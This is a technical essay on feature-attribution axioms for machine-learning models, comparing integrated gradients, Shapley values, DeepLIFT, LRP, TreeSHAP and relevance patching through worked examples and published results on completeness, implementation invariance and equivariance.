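Sundararajan and colleagues gave an example in which the two leading methods disagree. Let $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with input $(1, 3)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

On the straight line, the features are $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The first is always smaller, so the output equals $x_1$ along the whole line and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. Integrated gradients therefore give $(1, 0)$. For the Shapley value, switching on either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and switching on the other then raises it to 1. Whichever feature is switched on second gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

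Both methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. The function is symmetric, but the features have different values, 1 and 3, so the symmetry axiom doesn't require equal scores. Shapley's own version does require them, because it applies to $v$, in which the two features are interchangeable. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

Which score is more faithful depends on which changes to the input count. If $x_2$ moves from 3 to 2 or to 4, the output stays at 1, which fits the score of 0 from integrated gradients. If $x_2$ drops to 0, the output falls by 1. The score of 0 captures none of this drop, and the Shapley value of one half captures only half of it. Integrated gradients describe small changes well here, while the Shapley value at least reflects that removing either feature changes the output.

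Further axioms can separate the methods, but they just restate the choice between them. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) discusses demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it must not lower its score. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline satisfies this and integrated gradients don't. In the min example with $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts its integrated-gradients score from 0.9 to 0, because $x_2$ is now the smaller input. Proportionality favours integrated gradients. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 3)$, they give $(16, 48)$, in proportion to the input values, and the Shapley value gives $(19, 45)$. The 2022 paper describes proportionality as desirable in computer vision, whereas Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think that at first glance it makes more sense for sharing costs.

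Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also argue from the function $x_1^{100}x_2$ at the input $(2, 2)$ with a zero baseline. The Shapley value splits the output evenly between the two features, which they call naive. Integrated gradients give $x_1$ a share of 100/101, which matches its share of the factors in the product. But setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so an even split isn't naive if the goal is to measure the effect of removing a feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that there is probably no single best method.

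### What complete and linear scores can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result than the min example about what a user can learn from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity.

Their theorem concerns the model's behaviour near the input. A user wants to know how the output changes when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ in either direction, and must decide between two possibilities, such as "it rises" and "it falls", from the attribution alone. Any rule for deciding has two success rates, one for models with each behaviour, and each is the worst case over all the models under consideration. A coin flip scores one half on both, and always giving the same answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. They prove that no rule can make the two rates add up to more than 1, so none is guaranteed to beat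 guessing.

It has three premises:

- The attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity. A weak form of linearity is enough, in which a feature's score in a sum of one-feature functions depends only on its own term.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. A black image or an average customer usually does.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks are, but linear models aren't.

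A one-feature example shows how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and consider how the model behaves between 0.9 and 1.1. Model A outputs $x$. Model B outputs $2 - x$ in this range, but below 0.9 it falls linearly to 0 at the baseline. Both models output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature near the input raises A's output and lowers B's. Changing a model's output at the baseline changes the score without changing the behaviour near the input, so any local behaviour can be paired with any score.

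The theorem applies to two practical questions. One is recourse, such as whether a loan applicant should raise or lower some figure to improve the predicted outcome. The other is whether a model is sensitive to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The plain gradient fails sensitivity(a), but it answers the second question perfectly if the neighbourhood is small enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't directly cover this case, because it assumes features that can take many values, while a criterion is either applied or not. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion can help in some combinations and harm in others, and these effects can average out to zero.

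The theorem is about worst cases, and trained networks may not look like model B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied more typical cases. They proved that for simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve, the score at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope in more than a quarter of cases for a range of baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then varied single features by up to 10% of their range to find the right answers to both practical questions. SHAP (a widely used package that estimates Shapley values) and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

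The experiments used small networks and tested local questions, which completeness was never designed to answer. Integrated gradients, and Shapley values with a fixed baseline, are informative about a different question. If only one feature differs from the baseline, both methods give it a score equal to the effect of resetting it to its baseline value. But people do use the scores to decide whether to increase or decrease a feature, and the experiments count more heavily against that use than the theorem does.

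Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state the question precisely and then test the model directly, by changing the feature many times and recording the outputs. This can take a lot of computation. They estimate that testing whether a model is sensitive to ten watermark pixels, when its output can't change too fast, would take about 20,000 evaluations to catch over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

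### When the axioms force agreement

Model B owes its misleading score to the bend between the input and the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove what happens when a model bends very little. Any smooth function equals its tangent plane at the input plus a remainder $R$. The tangent plane is a sum of one-feature functions, so completeness, dummy and linearity leave only one way to score it. Every method that satisfies the three axioms must therefore give

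$$A(F) = \nabla F(x) \odot (x - x') + A(R)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. In other words, every such method returns the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus its own way of dividing the remainder. For $n$ features between 0 and 1, Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that this last part has length at most $LnM/2$. Here $M$ is the function's greatest curvature, and $L$ limits how much the scores can change when the function's values change slightly.

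Integrated gradients don't have a finite $L$ in general, because a function can have tiny values and still be steep. A similar bound still holds, because the gradient at any point on the straight line differs from the gradient at the input by at most $M$ times the distance between the two points.

The axioms therefore force the methods that satisfy them to agree on a nearly linear model, so this agreement is not independent evidence that any of the methods is right about anything else. The scores are still informative about small changes, since they nearly equal the gradient multiplied by a known distance. On a strongly curved model, the bound allows large differences. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the gradient term is $(1, 1)$ and the usual scores are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so the remainder changes each score by one half.

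Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and dummy are too restrictive, and keep only linearity. In the simplest version of their alternative, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature has its actual value and the others vary evenly over their ranges. A feature that the model ignores then gets a score equal to the model's overall average output, so a score of zero would no longer indicate an irrelevant feature.

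### Ranking features that carry the same information

Many users look only at the order of the features, and one might hope that an order is more robust than the scores. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that it can't be when features are collinear, meaning that they are strongly correlated. Their theorem rules out a ranking with all three of these properties:

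- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do. (This is agreement with the scores, not with what the model does when someone changes the features.)
- Stable: it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- Complete: it puts every pair of features in some order, without ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.

To prove this, suppose that one trained model scores $x_1$ above $x_2$ and another scores $x_2$ above $x_1$. A complete ranking must choose an order. If it is also stable, it must use that order for both models, so it contradicts one model's scores.

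The symmetry argument explains why such pairs of models exist. Suppose that swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves the data distribution unchanged, and that if training can produce a model, it can also produce that model with the two inputs swapped. The swapped model predicts equally well on average, and its scores for the two features are swapped too. Models therefore come in pairs, and a fixed order of the two features that agrees with one model in a pair disagrees with the other. If training is equally likely to produce either, the order agrees with at most half of the models. The copied column from the previous section is the extreme case, with scores of $(t, 0)$ for the model $x_1$ and $(0, t)$ for the model $x_2$.

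This argument depends on the features being interchangeable in the data. Correlation makes the disagreement large because it lets a model rely heavily on one feature without losing accuracy. When the features have different effects on the outcome, the order can become stable, but Caraker and colleagues' experiments give conflicting results on how different the effects must be. With a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, the order flipped in 48% of comparisons in one experiment and in none in another.

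The flip rate is typically lower than the theorem's one half. In simulated data with ten features in two correlated groups, retraining reversed the order of features from the same group 16–19% of the time. On a well-known breast cancer dataset, though, the reported flip rate is 48%, and rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets surveyed.

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up complete rankings. Averaging the scores of 25 separately trained models cut the flips in the simulated data to between 3% and 4%, and interchangeable features should end up tied. The average describes which features models trained on this data tend to use, which may be what a scientist wants. But a person refused a loan was refused by one particular model, and if that model used income and not the debt ratio, a tie between the two features would misdescribe the decision. The researchers recognise this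 distinction and suggest also reporting the single model's scores, with a warning that they are unstable.

A change in the ranking after retraining isn't necessarily a fault in the explanation. If the old and new models respond differently to a change in a single feature, a faithful explanation should differ between them.

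## Implementation invariance: same function, same explanation

Implementation invariance concerns networks that never respond differently to anything. Networks $F$ and $G$ are functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs on all inputs, whatever happens inside them. The axiom requires their attributions to be identical for any choice of input and baseline:

$$F(x) = G(x)\ \text{for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A_i(F) = A_i(G)\ \text{for every feature } i$$

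The notation $A_i(F)$ in the previous section implies implementation invariance, because it makes the scores depend only on the network's function. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) described the property as an ideal, and Sundararajan and colleagues made it an axiom the following year. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that without it, scores might carry information about incidental things such as the architecture.

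Many methods satisfy the axiom automatically. Shapley values with a fixed baseline use only the network's outputs, and integrated gradients use only the derivatives of its function. Most methods that violate the axiom pass credit backwards through the layers using their own rules. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are two of the best known.

### One function, two networks

Sundararajan and colleagues showed the failure with two small networks:

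$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The first network subtracts 1 after the inner ReLU and the second subtracts it before. This changes the input to the outer ReLU only when $x_1$ is below 1. That input is then zero or negative in both networks, so both output 0. The networks are therefore functionally equivalent.

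At the input $(3, 1)$ both networks output 1, and at the baseline $(0, 0)$ both output 0. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, the features are $(3\alpha, \alpha)$ and the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$. The gradient is zero for the first half of the line and $(1, -1)$ for the second half. For both networks, integrated gradients therefore give $3 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5$ to $x_1$ and $1 \times (-\tfrac12) = -0.5$ to $x_2$.

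At each ReLU, DeepLIFT divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input, with both changes measured between the baseline and the network's actual input. It then multiplies these ratios together as it works back to each feature.

| Step | In $f$ | In $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change that $x_1$ sends to the outer ReLU | 3 | 2 |
| Change that $x_2$ sends to the outer ReLU | −1 | −1 |
| Total change entering the outer ReLU | 2 (from −1 to 1) | 1 (from 0 to 1) |
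| Change leaving the outer ReLU | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio | ½ | 1 |
| DeepLIFT scores | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

In both networks, one unit of change falls below a threshold and has no effect on the output. In $f$ the threshold is at the outer ReLU, after the features have been combined, so DeepLIFT shrinks both features' scores in proportion. In $g$ it is at the inner ReLU, which only $x_1$ passes through, so DeepLIFT takes the whole unit from $x_1$'s score. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives the two networks different scores.

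The underlying cause is that DeepLIFT's ratios, often called discrete gradients, have no general chain rule. For ordinary gradients, the chain rule guarantees that multiplying and adding derivatives step by step gives the derivative of the whole function, however one divides the function into steps. Discrete gradients also multiply correctly if there is only one variable at each step, because the intermediate change cancels:

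$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h} \cdot \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta x} = \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta x}$$

The general formula that Sundararajan and colleagues present as an inequality has this one-variable form, so it doesn't show the failure, although their example does. The failure arises when several inputs are combined. The ratio of ½ in $f$ is an average over the whole move from −1 to 1, and DeepLIFT applies it to each feature's part of the move, even though it may not be right for each part.

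It isn't obvious which scores are better. Resetting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, and resetting $x_2$ raises it by 1, so scores that predicted the effect of resetting each feature alone would be $(1, -1)$. Integrated gradients are off by 0.5 on each feature, while DeepLIFT's scores for $g$ match on $x_2$ and are off by 1 on $x_1$.

The example does establish a minimum error. Resetting $x_1$ has the same effect in both networks, but DeepLIFT's scores imply an effect of 1.5 in one and 2 in the other. Whatever the true effect, at least one of these must be wrong by 0.25 or more. In general, if a method's scores are within $\xi$ of the true effects for two equivalent networks, the two networks' scores can't differ by more than $2\xi$. A method that breaks the axiom must therefore make some error about changes to the input, but satisfying the axiom doesn't limit the size of the error.

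### The argument for the axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning credit or blame for the output to the input features, which doesn't involve implementation. They add that a network with more weights than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and that training might settle on any of them for unimportant reasons such as the random starting point. Their argument has three premises:

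- An attribution divides the credit for a network's output among its input features.
- Functionally equivalent networks respond identically to every change in those features.
- Nothing else about the network matters to the person reading the attribution.

If all three premises are true, there is no reason for the attributions to differ. The premise about identical responses is true by definition, but one still has to specify which output and which inputs count. Whether the claim that nothing else matters is true depends on what the reader wants to know.

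### Logits and probabilities

A network that chooses among several labels usually has two candidates for "the output". It first computes a score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Attribution methods often explain the logit of one label. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function $s(x)$ to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities. Every term in the softmax fraction gains the same factor $e^{s(x)}$, which cancels. But the gradient of each logit gains $\nabla s(x)$, which can be anything.

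For example, a network with two labels and logits $(x_1, 0)$ has probabilities that depend only on $x_1$. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits gives $(x_1 + 5x_2,\ 5x_2)$ and doesn't change the probabilities. But at the input $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients of the first logit change from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 5)$, so $x_2$ now gets most of the attribution even though it has no influence on any prediction.

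Integrated gradients don't violate the axiom here, because the two logits are different functions. But anyone using the classifier would call the two networks equivalent. The axiom guarantees the same attributions for both networks only if the attributions explain the probabilities or a quantity that depends only on them. The difference between two logits is one such quantity, since it equals $\log(p_i/p_j)$ and any term added to both logits cancels.

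*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a standard image classifier. After an alteration of this kind, heatmaps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, mostly regardless of the label, while heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change.

Common tests of faithfulness can miss the problem. If one deletes pixels and records the change in a logit, the shared function $s$ contributes to that change too. In the small example, resetting $x_2$ lowers the first logit by 5, exactly as its score implies, so the attribution passes the test even though it is badly misleading about the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording changes in probability or accuracy.

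They also ask why logit gradients usually look sensible if these gradients could be arbitrary. They hypothesize that the logits contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that heatmaps look good when this model resembles the real images. In their experiments, training networks to increase the resemblance made the gradients more structured and explanatory, and reducing it had the opposite effect. If they are right, a plausible heatmap might partly reflect what the network has learned about dogs in general rather than what made it choose "dog" over "cat".

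### Equal on the data only

The axiom applies only to networks that agree on all inputs, including impossible ones. People usually compare networks on data, and agreement there is a much weaker condition. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) that for any classifier, one can construct another with the same training, validation and test error but arbitrarily manipulated explanations. They demonstrate this for several explanation methods, architectures and datasets.

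The copied column from earlier shows how such a construction can work. Suppose $x_2 = x_1$ in every real record, and compare the model $x_1$ with the model

$$x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

The added term is zero on every real record, so the two models make the same predictions there. At the input $(t, t)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give $(t, 0)$ for the first model and $((1 - c)t,\ ct)$ for the second. By choosing $c$, the model's builder can produce any pair of scores that adds up to $t$. The scores still describe the function correctly, because resetting $x_2$ alone lowers the second model's output by $ct$, but they mislead anyone who assumes they describe how the model treats real records.

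Strengthening the axiom to require the same attributions for models that agree on the data would conflict with the dummy and completeness axioms. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree on every real record here, but those two axioms together require the scores $(t, 0)$ for the first and $(0, t)$ for the second. Conditional Shapley values satisfy the stronger requirement by giving both models $(t/2, t/2)$, which violates the dummy axiom for the model's function.

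The axiom also doesn't cover networks that are almost equivalent, which are much more common. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to a network changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by 10. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the gradients of a network's training loss can likewise diverge a lot while the loss hardly changes. Exact equivalence arises mainly when someone rewrites a network, for instance by merging layers to make it run faster, or through symmetries of the weights such as reordering hidden units.

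### Function or mechanism

A person who was refused a loan wants to know what would have changed the decision, and that depends only on the function. An engineer might want to know how the network computes its output, and an invariant attribution doesn't show this. It gives $f$ and $g$ the same scores, so nobody can tell from them whether the network applies its threshold before or after subtracting $x_2$. The same is true of other networks that reach equal outputs through different circuits.

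Defenders of propagation methods can reply that the different scores for $f$ and $g$ reflect a real difference between the networks. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, describe methods such as LRP as explaining predictions in terms of messages passed between layers, which depend on the network's structure by design.

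I think this reply justifies less than it seems to.

DeepLIFT's scores of $(2, -1)$ for $g$ don't show where the threshold is, or even that there is one, because the linear function $\tfrac23 x_1 - x_2$ gets the same scores at the same input. One number per input feature can convey little about a mechanism.

Pahde and colleagues themselves treat the dependence on structure as a problem to fix. One source of it is batch normalisation, a layer that shifts and rescales the values passing through it by amounts that stay fixed once training ends. If a linear layer $Wx + b$ comes first, the two steps combine into a single linear layer:

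$$w\,\frac{(Wx + b) - \mu}{s} + \beta \;=\; \frac{wW}{s}\,x + \Big(\frac{w(b - \mu)}{s} + \beta\Big)$$

Merging a normalisation layer into a neighbouring linear layer leaves the function unchanged but can change LRP's scores. Researchers call this kind of rewriting canonization. It is simple in designs that place the normalisation directly after a linear layer. In DenseNets, where each block feeds many later ones, Pahde and colleagues first had to swap the normalisation with the ReLU next to it, using a ReLU with an adjusted threshold. Canonization generally improved explanations in all the architectures they tested, although the effect depended on which aspect of quality they measured. If the original scores had contained useful information about the mechanism, one would expect merging the layers to lose some of it. Canonization removes only the differences that someone has written a rule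 for, and merging normalisation layers does not reconcile $f$ and $g$.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending integrated gradients, applies the axiom to attributions from one hidden layer to a later one. If two networks always have the same activations in both layers, the attributions between those layers must be the same. Everything between the layers is treated as implementation, and the layers themselves are part of what needs explaining. By choosing layers that are closer together, an engineer can study more of the mechanism and still require invariance for each piece.

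### Two trees and a refused loan

Implementation dependence also affects explanation tools for tabular data. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features, such as whether income is above some threshold, and the branch it reaches determines its output. TreeSHAP is a popular algorithm for estimating Shapley values in models made of such trees. Its original, "path-dependent" version handles a missing feature by following both branches and averaging the results, weighted by how many training records went each way.

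Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, construct two trees that compute the same function of two features. The output is 2.03 whenever $x_2$ is negative. When $x_2$ is positive, it is 1 if $x_1$ is negative and 2 if $x_1$ is positive. One tree asks about $x_2$ first and the other asks about $x_1$ first. For records with negative $x_1$ and positive $x_2$, which make up 27% of the data, their example works out as follows:

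| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree that asks about $x_2$ first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree that asks about $x_1$ first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Interventional Shapley values, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

When only $x_1$ is known, path-dependent TreeSHAP estimates the probability that $x_2$ is negative differently in the two trees. In the tree that splits on $x_2$ first, it uses the share among all records, 34%. In the other tree, it has already followed the branch for negative $x_1$, so it uses the share among those records, 55%. Whether the method takes known features into account when it fills in a missing one therefore depends on the order of the splits.

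Changing the sign of $x_1$ raises the output by 1, and changing the sign of $x_2$ raises it by 1.03, so the features matter almost equally. Their interventional scores are also close. TreeSHAP is less faithful here because it scores one feature clearly above the other for each tree, and the higher-scoring feature differs between the trees.

Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that standard training criteria would rate the two trees almost equally, so training could plausibly produce either. They also mention that United States law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision, and here the main factor could depend on the order in which a tree tests the features. The newer interventional version of TreeSHAP, which is now the default, avoids this problem because it estimates values that depend only on the function. However, it needs a sample of background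 records and gets slower as the sample grows.

### Relevance propagation and leaving one feature out

LRP starts with the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back layer by layer, so that the total stays the same. In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution. If $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and input $i$ contributes $x_i w_{ij}$ to it, then

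$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

The $z^+$ rule, one of many variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, counts only positive contributions. Suppose a network computes $x_1$ as $x_1 + x_2 - x_2$, with a separate hidden unit for each term. At the input $(1, 1)$, the rule ignores the negative term and splits the relevance equally between the other two, so $x_2$ gets a score of ½ even though the output doesn't depend on it.

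Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found a similar failure in image classifiers. They placed four photographs in a grid and connected each output to only one of them, so any credit given to the other three was an error. When they rewrote the network in an equivalent form, LRP with the $z^+$ rule credited photographs that had no connection to the output. With carefully chosen rules, though, LRP could do better than every other method they tested.

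Transformers add a further difficulty because they multiply activations together. Their attention layers compute weights $A$ from the input and multiply them by another set of activations, the values $V$, to get $AV$. A recent variant of LRP called AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You et al., 2025) shows that this breaks implementation invariance even for $x_1x_2x_3$. At the input $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24, the scores are $(6, 6, 12)$ if the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$ and $(12, 6, 6)$ if it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$.

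They compare these scores with leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time and records the change in output. Leave-one-out gives 24 for each feature in both networks, since setting any factor to zero makes the product zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give 8 for each feature in both networks. These scores are invariant and treat the features equally, but each is only a third of the change in output from removing that feature.

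To test this on trained networks, You et al. built a simplified attention model without a softmax, so that the order of the multiplications did not affect the output. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits, then computed attributions under both orders using the same weights. The table shows the average correlations.

| Method | Between the two orders | With leave-one-out, by order |
|---|---|---|
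| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 and −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

Integrated gradients satisfy implementation invariance, yet their scores tend to be inversely related to the effects of removing pixels. You and colleagues conclude that invariance is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

The figures also suggest that implementation dependence is a small part of AttnLRP's problem. Two lists of scores that correlate at 0.79 with each other could both correlate at about 0.95 with a third list halfway between them. The dependence on order therefore does not rule out close agreement with leave-one-out, and something else must account for most of the drop to nearly zero.

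Experiments by You and colleagues on BERT, a language model from 2018, suggest that the softmax inside the attention layers is one such cause. They compared AttnLRP with an older variant, CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. On short movie-review sentences, the average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. Using the CP-LRP rule in only the last six of the twelve layers raised the correlation slightly, to 0.55. On longer reviews, the two variants were about equal, at 0.26 and 0.25, and integrated gradients scored zero.

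CP-LRP is no more implementation invariant than AttnLRP. It treats one factor of a product as constant and assigns all the relevance to the other, so its scores depend on which factor the designers call the weights. Both methods still predicted the effect of removing single words better than integrated gradients, which satisfies implementation invariance.

Leave-one-out is also only one standard of faithfulness, and it has the weaknesses of deletion tests described earlier. You et al. also removed words cumulatively and measured how well each method separated important words from unimportant ones. On the short sentences, AttnLRP scored 0.83, CP-LRP 0.79 and leave-one-out itself 0.78.

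### Predicting activation patching

A second study from 2025 reports a striking success for propagation rules. It uses them to predict the results of activation patching, in which one overwrites an activation with a stored one. For a component with activation $n$, an output measure $L$, and a pair of prompts, the effect is

$$c(n) = L\big(\text{original run with } n \leftarrow n_{\text{patch}}\big) - L\big(\text{original run}\big)$$

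This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects at once, using two forward runs and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient:

$$\hat c(n) = (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

The estimate is accurate if the output changes at a steady rate as the activation changes, but in large language models it often doesn't. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP.

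They tested both methods on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They paired each of 100 prompts with a version that swapped the two names' roles, and measured the difference between two logits, which the softmax shift can't affect. The table shows how well each shortcut's estimates correlated with activation patching results for three of the eight models. The MLP is the part of each transformer layer that processes every position separately, and the residual stream is the running total that all the layers add to.

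| Model and component | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| GPT-2 Large, residual stream | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| Qwen2-7B, MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |

The gradient satisfies implementation invariance, but it predicted almost nothing for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. RelP did better on those outputs, but its advantage was smaller for attention outputs, where the gradient did slightly better on GPT-2 Small. RelP was also much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

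One of RelP's rules shows how a propagation coefficient can predict the effect of patching more accurately than a gradient. Transformers repeatedly normalise their activations. In a simplified version, the network divides a vector by its length, so $(5, 0)$ becomes $(1, 0)$. Suppose patching replaces $(5, 0)$ with $(0, 5)$. The first normalised number falls from 1 to 0. The gradient of that number is zero at $(5, 0)$, because a slight stretch or turn of the vector hardly changes the number, so attribution patching predicts no effect. RelP treats the length as a constant 5 and predicts a change of $-5/5 = -1$, which matches the actual change.

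The rule works here because both vectors have the same length. If patching replaced $(5, 0)$ with $(10, 0)$, the normalised vector wouldn't change. The gradient would correctly predict no change, while RelP would wrongly predict a rise of 1. Swapping two names in an otherwise identical sentence probably leaves most lengths similar, which would favour RelP. Removing a word is a different kind of change, so success at predicting the effect of one doesn't guarantee success at predicting the effect of the other.

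The two studies also used different rules. You and colleagues traced AttnLRP's errors to splitting products equally and to its rule for the softmax. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention in any model, and split products only in the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, which contain an extra multiplication. On GPT-2, RelP's coefficients are ordinary gradients of a network in which certain factors, such as the lengths above, are held constant. The chain rule applies to those gradients, so regrouping the remaining steps doesn't change them. RelP still depends on the implementation, because someone has to choose which factors to hold constant, but it avoids the failure that swapped the scores for $x_1x_2x_3$. Splitting products can't fully explain the weaker results on Qwen2-7B, because RelP reached 0.981 for MLP outputs in the smaller Qwen2 model with the same rules.

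Implementation invariance concerns whether two equivalent networks get the same explanation, while the correlation of 0.956 measures how well an explanation matches the results of interventions on one network as its developers wrote it. A method can therefore depend on how a network is written and still make good predictions about that version. Activation patching satisfies the axiom in Apollo Research's sense, because its result depends only on the chosen activation and on the function from there to the output. RelP doesn't fully satisfy the axiom, but it can still serve as a shortcut for estimating the result of activation patching.

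## Symmetries of the input, and why passing the test is not enough

Implementation invariance compares two networks on the same input. Another test keeps the network fixed and compares its explanations before and after a change to the input that doesn't affect the output. For example, shifting a picture sideways may leave an image classifier's output unchanged, as may reordering the list of atoms given to a network that classifies molecules. The heatmap for the shifted picture should then be the original heatmap, shifted by the same amount.

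Let $G$ be a group of transformations of the input, such as all sideways shifts. (A group includes the option of doing nothing, the reverse of each transformation, and the combination of any two.) Write $gx$ for the transformed input. A network is invariant under $G$ if $F(gx) = F(x)$ for every input $x$ and every $g$ in $G$. An explanation $e$ of such a network can behave well in either of two ways:

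$$\text{invariance: } e(gx) = e(x) \qquad\qquad \text{equivariance: } e(gx) = g\,e(x)$$

Attributions should be equivariant, because each score belongs to a feature and should move when that feature moves. Invariance suits explanations that have no position, such as a list of the training examples that most influenced an output, or a list of the concepts in a picture (e.g. "striped").

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turn these definitions into two scores:

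$$\mathrm{Inv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big[e(gx),\, e(x)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Equiv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big[e(gx),\, g\,e(x)\big]$$

Here $|G|$ is the number of transformations and $s$ measures similarity. For lists of real numbers, $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are perpendicular. For yes-or-no answers, $s$ is the fraction that match. A score of 1 means the explanation meets the requirement on that input.

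### Swapping two features

Swapping the features of $F = x_1x_2$ doesn't change its output, so the symmetry group consists of the swap and the identity. The table gives integrated gradients for the inputs $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, with two baselines. The last column gives the drop in output from resetting each feature alone to its baseline value.

| Baseline | Input | Integrated gradients | Effect of each reset |
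|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | $(2, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(2, 2)$ |
| $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 2)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(2, 2)$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(2, 1)$ | $(0.5, 1.5)$ | $(1, 2)$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 2)$ | $(0, 2)$ | $(0, 2)$ |

With the zero baseline, the scores are equivariant. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, equivariance requires scores of $(1.5, 0.5)$ at the input $(1, 2)$, but integrated gradients give $(0, 2)$. The cosine similarity of the two is 0.32. Averaging this with the similarity of 1 for leaving the input unchanged gives an equivariance score of 0.66.

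The baseline causes the failure. Swapping the features would turn the baseline $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, but the method keeps using $(1, 0)$, so it compares the swapped input with an unswapped baseline. If one swaps the baseline too, integrated gradients return the required $(1.5, 0.5)$.

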